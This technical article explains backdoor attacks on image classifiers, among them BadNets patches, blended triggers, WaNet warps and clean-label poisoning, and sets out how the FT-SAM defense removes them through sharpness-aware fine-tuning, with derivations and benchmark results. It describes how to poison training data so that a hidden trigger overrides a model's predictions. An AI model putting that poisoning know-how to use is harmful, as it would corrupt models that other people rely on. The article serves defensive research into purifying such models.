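# Sharpness-Aware Minimization as a Way to Remove Backdoors from Trained Models

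## Backdoors, plain fine-tuning and sharpness

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Purification means changing a trained model's weights so that the trigger stops working while the model keeps its normal accuracy. The simplest approach is plain fine-tuning (FT), which continues training the model on clean data. FT-SAM, a 2023 method, does the same with a different optimizer, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Nearly all of this research concerns image classifiers.

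### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The basic attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker stamps a small pattern on some of the training images, changes their labels to a target class, and lets training run as usual. The network must then classify both the ordinary and the stamped images as labeled, and a network with millions of weights can learn to do both. The result is like a classifier combined with a separate trigger detector that overrides it, except that one network does both jobs. In the paper's street-sign experiments, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign worked as a trigger, and the backdoor reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images by less than 1%.

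The attacker also chooses which class the model should predict for triggered images. An all-to-one (A2O) attack uses a single target class for all of them, while an all-to-all (A2A) attack uses class y + 1 for images of class y.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering very few training images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 altered images to a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000, and the model then identified more than 90% of inputs containing the trigger as the person the attacker had chosen. Tests of defenses alter a much larger share of the training data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, the paper that introduced FT-SAM, set the poisoning ratio at 10% in their main experiments. That is 5,000 altered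 images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

### What the defender has to work with

A user can acquire a backdoored model by paying someone else to train it or by downloading a pretrained one. Gu and colleagues assume the user checks accuracy on held-out images before accepting the model, and a well-made backdoor is designed to pass that check.

In the purification literature, the defender starts with a trained model that may contain a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues also give the defender a small clean sample, typically 5% of the training set (2,500 images on CIFAR-10), but no poisoned training data and no knowledge of the trigger or the target class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defenses, lists the same inputs for both FT and FT-SAM. Some other defenses receive the entire poisoned training set,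 so comparisons with them are not quite like for like.

The defender has no triggered images, so they can measure whether purification has hurt normal accuracy but not whether it has removed the backdoor. Researchers can measure both because they planted the backdoor themselves.

### Attack families

Later attackers mostly worked on the trigger. The BadNets patch is easy to spot, so Chen and colleagues spread their trigger over the whole image. Their blended attack replaces an image x with α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is a fixed image (Hello Kitty or random noise) and α is the blend ratio. A small α hides the pattern in the training data, and the attacker can raise α at attack time to increase the success rate.

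Patches and blends both leave high-frequency artifacts that the eye misses. Neighbouring pixels in a natural photograph mostly resemble one another, so when the image is written as a sum of waves, the low-frequency waves carry most of the energy. A patch adds high-frequency waves because it has hard edges, and blending two unrelated pictures adds them because it makes neighbouring pixels vary more. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found these artifacts in every existing trigger they examined, and a detector that looked for them caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. Filtering the high frequencies out of an old trigger weakened the attack too much, so they used optimization to find a smooth pattern, which gave the low-frequency attack (LF).

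*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps images slightly rather than adding a pattern to them, using the same smooth warping field for every image. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way learned pixel-level artifacts instead of the warp, which made the backdoor easier to detect. WaNet therefore adds a "noise" mode, in which some training images receive a randomly disturbed warp and keep their correct label, so that only the exact field triggers the backdoor. In a human inspection test, WaNet fooled people on 28% of images, compared with less than 8% for each of four older attacks.

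Many defenses assume that all triggered images share one pattern, but sample-specific attacks vary the trigger from image to image. The SSBA attack of Li, Li and colleagues (2020), described in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, uses an encoder-decoder network to hide a text string in each image, a technique from steganography. The resulting invisible noise differs between images. *Input-aware* attacks, described in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), use a generator network to make a new trigger for each input. Training also includes images that carry triggers made for other images but keep their correct labels, so that a trigger copied from one image to another does not activate the backdoor.

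In all of these attacks, the altered images carry wrong labels, which a person checking the labels might notice. Clean-label attacks alter only images that already belong to the target class. SIG overlays sinusoidal stripes, and CLA uses a small visible patch. According to Zhu and colleagues, such attacks work because they spoil the subject of the picture, so the network associates the trigger with the class instead. Finally, the Trojan attack plants its backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model.

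The table follows the classification of Wu and colleagues. "Training" in its second column means the attacker runs the training as well as supplying the data. WaNet counts as varying by image because the same warp changes different pixels in different images.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Visible trigger | Varies by image | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | data | yes | no | yes |
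| Blended | data | no | no | yes |
| LF | data | no | no | yes |
| SSBA | data | no | yes | yes |
| SIG | data | no | no | no |
| CLA | data | yes | no | no |
| Trojan | training | yes | no | yes |
| Input-aware | training | yes | yes | yes |
| WaNet | training | no | yes | yes |

### Scoring a defense

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it classifies as the attacker wants; Zhu and colleagues leave out images that belong to the target class anyway. They also introduced a score that combines the two, the defense effectiveness rating:

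DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in ACC) + 1] / 2

In their blended attack on CIFAR-10, the backdoored model had an ACC of 93.44% and an ASR of 97.71%. Plain fine-tuning lowered these to 92.48% and 82.22%, falls of 0.0096 and 0.1549, so the DER is (0.1549 − 0.0096 + 1) / 2, or about 0.573.

That DER is only slightly above the 0.5 that a defense scores by leaving the model untouched, and the trigger still works on four images in five. The highest possible DER also depends on how well the attack worked before the defense. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger image set, the all-to-all BadNets attack began with an ASR of only 27.81%, so even complete removal with no loss of accuracy would score about 0.64. Averages of DER across attacks mix these different maximums, so it is safer to read them alongside ASR and ACC.

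### Why plain fine-tuning might work, and why it might not

Plain fine-tuning on clean images is meant to make the model forget the backdoor. Networks tend to lose abilities that their current training data no longer requires. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't reward the model for responding to it, and the response may weaken as the weights change.

But the weights have to move, and fine-tuning on clean data may barely move them. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal at the output is the predicted probability of each class minus the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the rest). If the model already gives the right class a probability of 99.9%, the error for that class is only about 0.001 in size, and the weight updates shrink in proportion. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that plain fine-tuning is weak because the backdoored model already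 fits the clean data, so the updates are too small to move it away from its current solution. Weights that serve mainly to detect the trigger may change even less, since clean images barely activate them.

The set-up of these experiments favours that outcome. The clean sample comes from the original training set, so the model has already seen most of those images. Fine-tuning on new images would give it more errors to correct. The clean-label attacks are a partial exception. To reach a 10% poisoning ratio on CIFAR-10, the attacker must alter the whole target class, and the SIG and CLA models start with an ACC of about 84.5%, compared with 92 to 94% for the other attacks. Plain fine-tuning therefore has more to learn on the SIG and CLA models and will probably change them more.

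An early experiment also suggests that retraining may not make a model forget its backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of U.S. traffic signs to recognize Swedish ones, and the original trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

### Sharp and flat minima

If small gradients keep the model where it is, SAM might get it moving because it computes its gradient at different weights. What SAM offers can also be understood through the shape of the loss surface, which is the loss plotted against all the weights. Training ends near a minimum, which is sharp if the loss climbs steeply when the weights move a little and flat if the loss stays low over a wide region.

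Sharpness is usually measured with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum w, a small change ε in the weights raises the loss by about ½ εᵀHε. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the steepest direction, so a step of length ρ can raise the loss by at most about ½ρ² times that eigenvalue. The trace of H, the sum of all its eigenvalues, is proportional to the average curvature over all directions. A model can have low average curvature and still have a few very steep directions.

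A toy network with two weights, a and b, and loss (ab − 1)² illustrates this. Every pair with ab = 1 gives zero loss. At a = b = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction tangent to the curve ab = 1. A step of length 0.1 from this point in the worst direction raises the loss to about 0.02.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, built an optimizer around this picture. Ordinary training minimizes the loss L(w) at the current weights. SAM minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of them:

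min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

The inner maximum equals the loss at w plus the sharpness, defined here as the most by which the loss at a nearby point can exceed the loss at w. Finding the true worst point would take too much computation, so SAM approximates it by taking one step of length ρ uphill along the gradient. It then computes a second gradient there and applies that gradient to the original weights. Each update therefore needs two backward passes, where ordinary training needs one.

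SAM was designed to improve accuracy on unseen data, and on CIFAR-10 it reduced the test error of one standard architecture from 2.2% to 1.6%. A supporting theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, the loss on unseen data is at most the worst training loss near the current weights plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. The bound covers new data from the same distribution as the training sample. If that sample is clean, images with a trigger lie outside the distribution, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect SAM to remove a backdoor. Expecting this also requires assuming that the backdoor depends on the model being in a sharp region.

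### The rescaling objection

Testing that claim requires a stable definition of sharpness, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the common definitions are not stable. Most image classifiers use rectified units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights going into such a layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights coming out by α changes the Hessian but not the function the network computes. For any minimum of a one-hidden-layer rectifier network where the Hessian is not zero, Dinh and colleagues prove that some rescaling yields an identical function whose Hessian has a largest eigenvalue as big as one likes. Defining sharpness by volume, the size of the connected region where the loss stays low, also fails, because for these networks the volume is infinite at every minimum.

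In the toy network, for example, moving from (1, 1) to (3, 1/3) keeps the product at 1 and leaves the function unchanged, but the largest eigenvalue rises from 4 to about 18. A step of length 0.1 now raises the loss to about 0.09, because 0.1 is a large fraction of the smaller weight, 1/3. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves more generally that, in networks without rectifiers, the largest eigenvalue can grow without limit if one layer's weights are small enough.

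Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, give some reason to think that the problem matters in practice, not only in constructed examples with lopsided weights. They trained networks with varying batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, and measured how well sharpness ranked the networks by their generalization gap, the difference between loss on unseen data and loss on training data. Ordinary sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.174 with the gap. A version unaffected by rescaling the weights had a correlation of 0.636, although it did slightly worse than ordinary sharpness when only the dropout rate varied.

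Their version, adaptive sharpness, replaces the fixed ball of radius ρ with a region scaled to the size of each weight, so a large weight can move further than a small one. In the toy network, each weight can now change by a given percentage instead of a given amount. Raising both weights by 7% turns (1, 1) into (1.07, 1.07) and (3, 1/3) into (3.21, 0.357). The product is about 1.145 in both cases, so the two points count as equally sharp. The Adaptive SAM optimizer minimizes the worst loss over this region.

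Because of this objection, a lower Hessian eigenvalue after purification is weak evidence on its own that a backdoor is gone. Any treatment that changes the size of the weights can change the eigenvalue without affecting the backdoor. FT-SAM uses the adaptive form of SAM, but for a different reason. Zhu and colleagues found that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights, and adaptive SAM perturbs large weights most.

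## How sharpness-aware fine-tuning works, step by step

FT-SAM uses the same clean images and loss as plain fine-tuning but, like ordinary SAM, computes the gradient for each update at perturbed weights. It differs from ordinary SAM in how far it can perturb each weight.

### The objective

Zhu and colleagues write the problem as

min over w of [ max over ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here L is the average cross-entropy loss on the clean sample, and ρ, the perturbation radius, limits the change ε to the weights w. T is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the absolute values of the weights, |w₁|, |w₂| and so on. T⁻¹ε is therefore the list of changes with each one divided by the size of its weight, and the constraint amounts to

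(ε₁/w₁)² + (ε₂/w₂)² + … ≤ ρ²

This limits relative change, whereas ordinary SAM limits the distance the weights move. Replacing T with the identity matrix gives ordinary SAM back.

The values of ρ in the two methods are therefore not comparable. Foret and colleagues found 0.05 to be a solid default for ordinary SAM, while FT-SAM uses 2 or more. Most of the FT-SAM experiments use PreAct-ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights. If all the weights changed by the same percentage, ρ = 2 would let each change by about 0.06%. If only one weight changed, it could change by 200%, which is enough to reverse its sign. If every weight had a size of 0.01, ρ = 2 would allow a total movement of 0.02, less than the ordinary default of 0.05.

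Kwon and colleagues, who introduced T, define two versions of it. In the element-wise version, which FT-SAM uses, each weight has its own scale. In the filter-wise version, all the weights of a convolution filter share one scale, the filter's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Zhu and colleagues chose adaptive SAM for its effect on whole neurons with large weights. The filter-wise version seems to suit their argument at least as well, because the element-wise version strongly perturbs a neuron only through its individual large weights.

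### The inner step

Like ordinary SAM, FT-SAM only approximates the worst ε, by treating the loss near the current weights as a straight line. Write g for the gradient of the loss at w. For small ε,

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + εᵀg

The task is now to make εᵀg as large as the constraint allows. The allowed region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions of the larger weights, which makes the answer hard to read off directly. The substitution ε = Tu removes this difficulty. Since T⁻¹ε = u, the constraint becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, an ordinary ball, and εᵀg becomes uᵀTg. The product of u with a fixed vector is largest when u points in the same direction as that vector and is as long as possible, so

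u = ρ Tg / ‖Tg‖

Multiplying by T turns this back into a change in the weights:

ε = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖

T appears squared for two reasons. When two weights have equal gradients, a 1% change in the larger weight affects the loss more, so the larger weight receives a larger percentage change. The same percentage of a larger weight is also a larger amount. A weight four times the size of the other therefore moves sixteen times as far.

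A weight of exactly zero cannot move in this step, because its allowed range has no width. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of T for numerical stability, which also lets such a weight move. Zhu and colleagues omit the constant from their formula.

### The outer step and the loop

Having found ε, the algorithm updates the original weights with the gradient from the perturbed ones:

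w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε)

where η is the learning rate. The update treats ε as a constant, although ε depends on w. Foret and colleagues made the same simplification in ordinary SAM to save computation. When they kept the extra terms in an initial experiment, performance got worse, which surprised them.

The whole procedure is a short loop that starts from the backdoored model:

1. Draw a batch of images from the clean sample.
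2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on that batch at the current weights w.
3. Build T from the absolute values of the current weights.
4. Compute ε = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖.
5. Compute the gradient on the same batch again, this time at w + ε.
6. Return to w and subtract η times the gradient from step 5.
7. Repeat until the planned number of epochs (passes over the clean sample) is complete.

Each ε is thus an approximate worst case for one batch, and the next batch gets a new one.

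The inner step searches for weight changes that damage the model's performance on clean images, and the outer step makes the model less vulnerable to them. Neither step uses information about a trigger or a target class, so any removal of the backdoor is a side effect.

### A worked example

In an invented example small enough to follow by hand, a model has two weights, w = (2, 0.5), a gradient g = (0.1, 0.1) and ρ = 0.5.

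For adaptive SAM, T has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal. Then Tg = (0.2, 0.05), with a norm of about 0.206, and T²g = (0.4, 0.025). The perturbation is ε = 0.5 × (0.4, 0.025) / 0.206, or about (0.970, 0.061), which changes the large weight by 49% and the small one by 12%. Ordinary SAM rescales the gradient to length 0.5 and moves both weights by 0.354, which is 18% of the large weight and 71% of the small one.

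Suppose the model already fits its clean data, so that the gradient is a thousand times smaller, (0.0001, 0.0001). The perturbation doesn't change, because T²g and ‖Tg‖ shrink by the same factor. As in ordinary SAM, it depends on the gradient's direction but not its size.

Next, suppose the Hessian H, which measures curvature, has 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that increasing a weight by 1 raises its gradient by 0.1. The gradient at the perturbed weights is then g + Hε.

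| | Plain fine-tuning | Ordinary SAM | Adaptive SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation ε | none | (0.354, 0.354) | (0.970, 0.061) |
| Gradient applied when g = (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.135, 0.135) | (0.197, 0.106) |
| Gradient applied when g = (0.0001, 0.0001) | (0.0001, 0.0001) | (0.035, 0.035) | (0.097, 0.006) |

With the larger gradient, the three methods make fairly similar updates. With the tiny gradient, plain fine-tuning barely changes the weights, while adaptive SAM still applies a gradient of about 0.097 to the large weight. Plain fine-tuning would need a learning rate about 970 times higher to move that weight as far. This is how FT-SAM can keep changing a model that has little left to learn from the clean sample.

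The example favors SAM in one respect, because it shrinks the gradient but not the curvature. With cross-entropy loss, the curvature usually falls too as a model becomes confident. Consider a classifier with a single weight w that gives the right class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 7, that probability is 99.9%, and the gradient and second derivative are both only about 0.0009 in size. Ordinary SAM with ρ = 0.5 takes its gradient at w = 6.5, where it is only 1.6 times as large as at w = 7. Adaptive SAM with ρ = 0.5 halves the weight to 3.5, where the probability is 97.1% and the gradient is 32 times as large as at w = 7.

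So the perturbation has to be big enough to lower the model's confidence before the clean images produce a useful error signal again. In a network with millions of weights, each weight changes by a far smaller percentage than in this one-weight case, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Zhu and colleagues found that the average gradient in their backdoored models grew with ρ.

### Large steps and net movement

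A larger gradient does not necessarily move the model far. In the two-weight example, the gradient of 0.0001 and the curvature of 0.1 put the minimum only 0.001 away from each weight. At a learning rate of 0.01, one adaptive SAM step moves the large weight by 0.00097, almost the whole distance. Once the weights cross the minimum, the gradient changes sign, the perturbation reverses and the next update moves the weights back. If the curvature were the same everywhere, FT-SAM would therefore oscillate near the minimum.

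SAM can leave the neighbourhood of a minimum only if the curvature of the loss varies or the loss differs between batches. The curvature varies in the toy network with loss (ab − 1)², whose zero-loss curve ab = 1 is flattest at (1, 1). If ordinary SAM starts near (3, 1/3), it mostly bounces from one side of the curve to the other, but every update also moves it slightly along the curve toward (1, 1).

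In this network, adaptive SAM instead perturbs the weights in proportion to their values, so it scales a and b up or down by the same percentage. The gradient at the perturbed point is then perpendicular to the curve at the starting point, so the update has no component along the curve. This agrees with the definition of adaptive sharpness, under which every point on the curve is equally sharp.

Moving along the curve doesn't change the function the network computes, so a backdoor would survive. Adaptive SAM can reduce its own measure of sharpness only by changing that function, but it is not yet clear whether this changes the network's response to the trigger.

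### Why the update need not shrink large weights

Zhu and colleagues aim to shrink the norms of the neurons involved in the backdoor. They use a first-order expansion of the loss to find ε, but they don't expand the outer update. The derivation below is not theirs, but it follows from their formulas with ordinary calculus.

To first order in ε, the gradient that FT-SAM applies is

∇L(w + ε) ≈ g + Hε

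Plain fine-tuning updates the weights using only the gradient g. FT-SAM adds the term Hε, the Hessian multiplied by the weight perturbation. Because ε is largest for large weights, Hε also tends to be large for those weights and for any others whose gradients depend strongly on them.

But a large change can also increase a weight. In the two-weight example, both gradients are positive, so ε is positive and subtracting Hε shrinks the large weight. If the first gradient had been −0.0001, the first entry of ε would have been −0.970, and the update would have increased the weight of 2 by the same amount. The update also increases the weight in the single-weight classifier, because halving that weight raises the loss.

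The objective directly penalizes large weights. The allowed region depends on w, so shrinking a weight also narrows the range over which the inner step can move it, and the worst loss in that range tends to fall. The update loses this effect because it holds ε fixed.

The missing term appears if u is held fixed instead, which is the natural choice because the limit on u, ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, does not depend on the weights. Each perturbed weight is then wᵢ + |wᵢ|uᵢ. Its derivative with respect to wᵢ is 1 + εᵢ/wᵢ, so the chain rule gives

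gradient for weight i = (1 + εᵢ/wᵢ) × [∂L/∂wᵢ at w + ε]

FT-SAM keeps the 1 and drops εᵢ/wᵢ. If the loss is still rising in the direction of εᵢ at the perturbed point, the dropped term would pull the weight toward zero, whatever the weight's sign. In the example with the tiny gradient, it would contribute about 0.485 × 0.097 ≈ 0.047 for the large weight, so restoring it would make that weight shrink about 50% faster. Ordinary SAM has no such term because its allowed region is the same size everywhere.

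Even the full gradient would not guarantee that weights shrink. With the first gradient reversed, the factor 1 + εᵢ/wᵢ is about 0.515, so the large weight would still grow, but more slowly. The claim that FT-SAM shrinks the neurons behind a backdoor therefore needs support from measurements. Zhu and colleagues reported that these neurons shrank in the last convolutional layer of their networks.

### The settings in the original experiments

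Zhu and colleagues ran both plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 256. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each update over into the next, and weight decay of 0.0001, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. They tested three image sets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The table also gives the values of ρ for their second network, VGG19-BN, and the approximate number of updates, calculated from the sample size, batch size and number of epochs.

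| Image set | Clean images (5%) | ρ on PreAct-ResNet18 | ρ on VGG19-BN | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2 | 6 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,000 | 8 | 6 | 100 | 2,000 |
| GTSRB | 1,960 | 8 | 6 | 50 | 400 |

Weight decay at this strength shrinks the weights very little. On CIFAR-10, each update directly removes about one millionth of each weight, and momentum multiplies the eventual effect by ten, so 1,000 updates shrink the weights by about 1%. Plain fine-tuning uses the same decay, so any clear difference in weight norms between the two methods has to come from the perturbation.

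The documentation page for the released code, BackdoorBench's *defense.ft_sam*, also lists a switch for adaptive SAM, a minimum and maximum for ρ, and a setting for label smoothing. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the right class to slightly below 1, so a very confident model still has an error to correct. Comparing FT-SAM with label smoothing to plain fine-tuning without it would test two changes at once.

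### Choosing the perturbation radius

A small ρ keeps the gradient close to that of plain fine-tuning, and a large ρ can reduce clean accuracy, especially when the clean sample is small. Zhu and colleagues tested values from 1 to 8 on CIFAR-10 against four attacks: BadNets with a single target class, blended, input-aware and LF. Small values did not always remove the backdoor completely, most noticeably with the blended and LF attacks. A larger ρ often removed it faster. They concluded that the method is not very sensitive to ρ, which they attributed to the scaling by weight size. The conference paper gives the poisoning ratio in this test as 10%, while an earlier version gives 5% for what appears to be the same figure.

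Their other choices suggest somewhat more sensitivity to ρ. With the same network, they used a ρ four times as large on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB as on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, they tripled ρ when they changed the network to VGG19-BN. At lower poisoning ratios of 5% and 1%, they found that adjusting ρ dynamically between 2 and 10 often worked better. When they replaced T with the identity matrix to test ordinary SAM, they reduced ρ to 0.5 to protect clean accuracy.

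Choosing ρ is harder for a real defender, who has no triggered images. The defender can tell when ρ is too large, because clean accuracy falls, but not when it is too small. A cautious defender might therefore raise ρ until clean accuracy starts to fall, then use the largest value that preserved it. This rule relies on some values of ρ both removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test supports that assumption for four attacks on one network.

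### The cost of each step

Each FT-SAM update takes about twice as long as a plain fine-tuning update because of the second gradient. According to *Do Sharpness-based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (2024), computing T⁻¹ for the scaling adds negligible computation, and adaptive SAM can be as efficient as ordinary SAM.

The total computation is modest because the clean sample is small. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 2,500 images for 100 epochs, with two gradients per image in each epoch, takes 500,000 image gradients. That equals ten epochs of ordinary training on the full 50,000 images.

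SAM's extra computation matters when comparing it with plain fine-tuning. Foret and colleagues compensated by also running ordinary training for twice as many epochs as SAM, and reported the better of the standard and doubled runs. Zhu and colleagues gave plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM the same number of epochs, so FT-SAM computed twice as many gradients. Doubling the epochs for plain fine-tuning would have made the comparison fairer, though it probably would not help much if plain fine-tuning stalls because its gradients are tiny.

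## The original controlled tests against plain fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning may be weak because the weights of a well-fitted model barely change, and FT-SAM may be stronger because its gradient stays large. If so, the gap between the two methods should be wide for models that fit their clean images closely and narrow for models that don't. Zhu and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments to show that FT-SAM works, but the experiments cover enough attacks to check this prediction.

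The tests used the nine attacks described earlier, counting BadNets twice, once with a single target class and once as an A2A attack. Each attack was run on PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN, using images from CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, except that SIG and CLA were run only on CIFAR-10. Those two attacks can alter only images of the target class, and CIFAR-10 is the only set where one class makes up 10% of the training images, the share the attacker altered in the main experiments. This gave 52 combinations of attack, network and image set. The defender had 5% clean data in the main experiments.

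The attacks use the default settings of BackdoorBench, which comes from the same research group. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets trigger is a 3 × 3 pixel white square in the lower right corner, and the blended attack mixes in a Hello Kitty picture at a ratio of 0.1.

### CIFAR-10 results by attack family

The table gives the results for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

| Family | Attack | ASR before | ASR after FT | ASR after FT-SAM | ACC before | ACC after FT | ACC after FT-SAM |
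|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | BadNets, one target | 93.79 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 91.82 | 90.29 | 92.21 |
| Fixed patch | BadNets, A2A | 74.42 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 91.89 | 91.07 | 91.87 |
| Fixed patch | Trojan | 99.99 | 35.50 | 4.12 | 93.47 | 92.59 | 92.75 |
| Fixed whole-image pattern | Blended | 97.71 | 82.22 | 4.91 | 93.44 | 92.48 | 92.44 |
| Fixed whole-image pattern | LF | 99.06 | 93.89 | 3.81 | 93.01 | 92.37 | 91.07 |
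| Varies by image | SSBA | 97.07 | 90.04 | 2.80 | 92.88 | 92.47 | 92.12 |
| Varies by image | Input-aware | 98.35 | 65.85 | 1.07 | 94.03 | 93.00 | 93.76 |
| Varies by image | WaNet | 98.90 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 92.80 | 93.14 | 92.87 |
| Clean-label | CLA | 99.93 | 10.76 | 3.52 | 84.55 | 90.38 | 90.72 |
| Clean-label | SIG | 97.87 | 5.74 | 0.80 | 84.49 | 90.47 | 91.16 |
| | Average | 95.71 | 38.81 | 2.47 | 91.24 | 91.83 | 92.10 |

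FT-SAM's advantage over plain fine-tuning is largest for the blended, LF and SSBA attacks, where it lowers the ASR by 77 to 90 points more. The difference is 65 points for the input-aware attack. It is only 5 to 7 points for the clean-label attacks, because plain fine-tuning already removes most of those backdoors, and almost nothing for BadNets and WaNet. FT-SAM's average clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of plain fine-tuning, although it is 1.3 points lower on LF.

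The type of trigger explains only part of the pattern. WaNet and SSBA both change different pixels in every image, yet plain fine-tuning removes WaNet completely and leaves SSBA almost intact. SIG and blended both lay a fixed pattern over the whole image, and fine-tuning also has opposite results on them.

A classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies 8% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the ASR would be a little under 1% even without a backdoor. FT-SAM comes close to that level for BadNets, input-aware, SIG and WaNet. The 3 to 5% that remains for the other attacks could be a weak remnant of the backdoor, or the trigger may make the images harder to classify. Showing the same triggered images to a network that never had a backdoor would distinguish these explanations.

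FT-SAM also achieves most of its reduction in attack success rate (ASR) early. On the blended attack, the ASR fell from 97.71% to about 28% in the first epoch, which is ten updates, and reached 5% after seven epochs.

### Why plain fine-tuning weakens clean-label backdoors

The SIG and CLA models start with an accuracy of only about 84.5%, probably because the attacker altered every training image in the target class, which on CIFAR-10 is airplanes. The network never saw an unmarked airplane, so it could learn the trigger instead of what airplanes look like. Misclassifying every clean airplane in the test set and getting about 94% of the other nine classes right would give an overall accuracy of 84.6%, almost exactly the observed figure.

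These two models can therefore still learn from the clean sample. If the 2,500 images are spread evenly over the classes, about 250 of them are unmarked airplanes. Nothing in those images trains the network to ignore the trigger, but correcting so many errors changes the weights a lot, which mostly removes the backdoor. Both methods also raise the accuracy to between 90% and 91%.

For CLA, Wu and colleagues found that the backdoored model had 92% accuracy on the clean images used for fine-tuning when the poisoning ratio was 10%, and 99% when it was 5%. They also found that plain fine-tuning changed the network's responses to triggered images much more at 10% than at 5%.

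If this explanation is right, clean-label backdoors should become hard to remove when the attacker poisons only half of the airplane images. Zhu and colleagues' supplementary experiments include that case, with a poisoning ratio of 5% on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ACC before (10% poisoned) | ASR after FT | ASR after FT-SAM | ACC before (5% poisoned) | ASR after FT | ASR after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
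| CLA | 84.55 | 10.76 | 3.52 | 93.47 | 96.29 | 5.70 |
| SIG | 84.49 | 5.74 | 0.80 | 93.29 | 92.41 | 0.61 |
| Trojan | 93.47 | 35.50 | 4.12 | 93.61 | 99.87 | 6.84 |
| WaNet | 92.80 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 93.38 | 19.96 | 0.80 |
| Average of all ten attacks | 91.24 | 38.81 | 2.47 | 93.04 | 64.24 | 3.91 |

The prediction holds in these runs. With normal starting accuracy, the clean-label backdoors survive plain fine-tuning about as well as the blended one does, and FT-SAM's advantage on them grows from a few points to about 90. The small gain on clean-label attacks in the main experiments therefore seems to come from poisoning an entire class, not from a general property of clean-label triggers. Plain fine-tuning also did worse against Trojan and WaNet at 5%, where starting accuracy hardly changed, so fit to the clean data can't be the whole explanation.

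Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They plotted the features that a network computes just before its final layer. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, the triggered images formed a cluster clearly separate from real images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups overlapped. When the groups are separate, a small change to the final layer is enough to stop the network from assigning triggered images to the target class. When they overlap, the earlier layers have to change as well, and plain fine-tuning changes them too little. This explanation and the one about poor fit both predict that plain fine-tuning will do worse at low poisoning ratios, and they could both be true.

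Zhu and colleagues also tested a poisoning ratio of 1%, but their results for plain fine-tuning contain an error. All ten accuracies and all ten ASRs match the 5% figures to two decimals, although the backdoored models are different, so the 5% figures were probably copied into the 1% table by mistake. As a result, plain fine-tuning appears to strengthen the blended backdoor, raising its ASR from 73.88% to 83.63%. FT-SAM's figures at 1% do differ from those at 5% and look normal, with an average ASR of 3.21% and an average accuracy of 92.64%. For plain fine-tuning at this ratio, Min and colleagues are a better guide. They found that it left an ASR of 99.83% for BadNets and 94.83% for CLA.

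### Other image sets and a second network

Across the 52 combinations, the highest ASR after FT-SAM was 7.50%, against CLA on VGG19-BN. Plain fine-tuning left the ASR above 50% in 20 of them. In the averages below, the CIFAR-10 rows cover ten attacks and the others cover eight.

| Image set | Network | ACC before | ACC after FT | ACC after FT-SAM | ASR after FT | ASR after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
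| CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 91.24 | 91.83 | 92.10 | 38.81 | 2.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19-BN | 87.90 | 89.60 | 89.22 | 16.35 | 2.83 |
| GTSRB | PreAct-ResNet18 | 97.35 | 98.09 | 97.02 | 62.43 | 0.57 |
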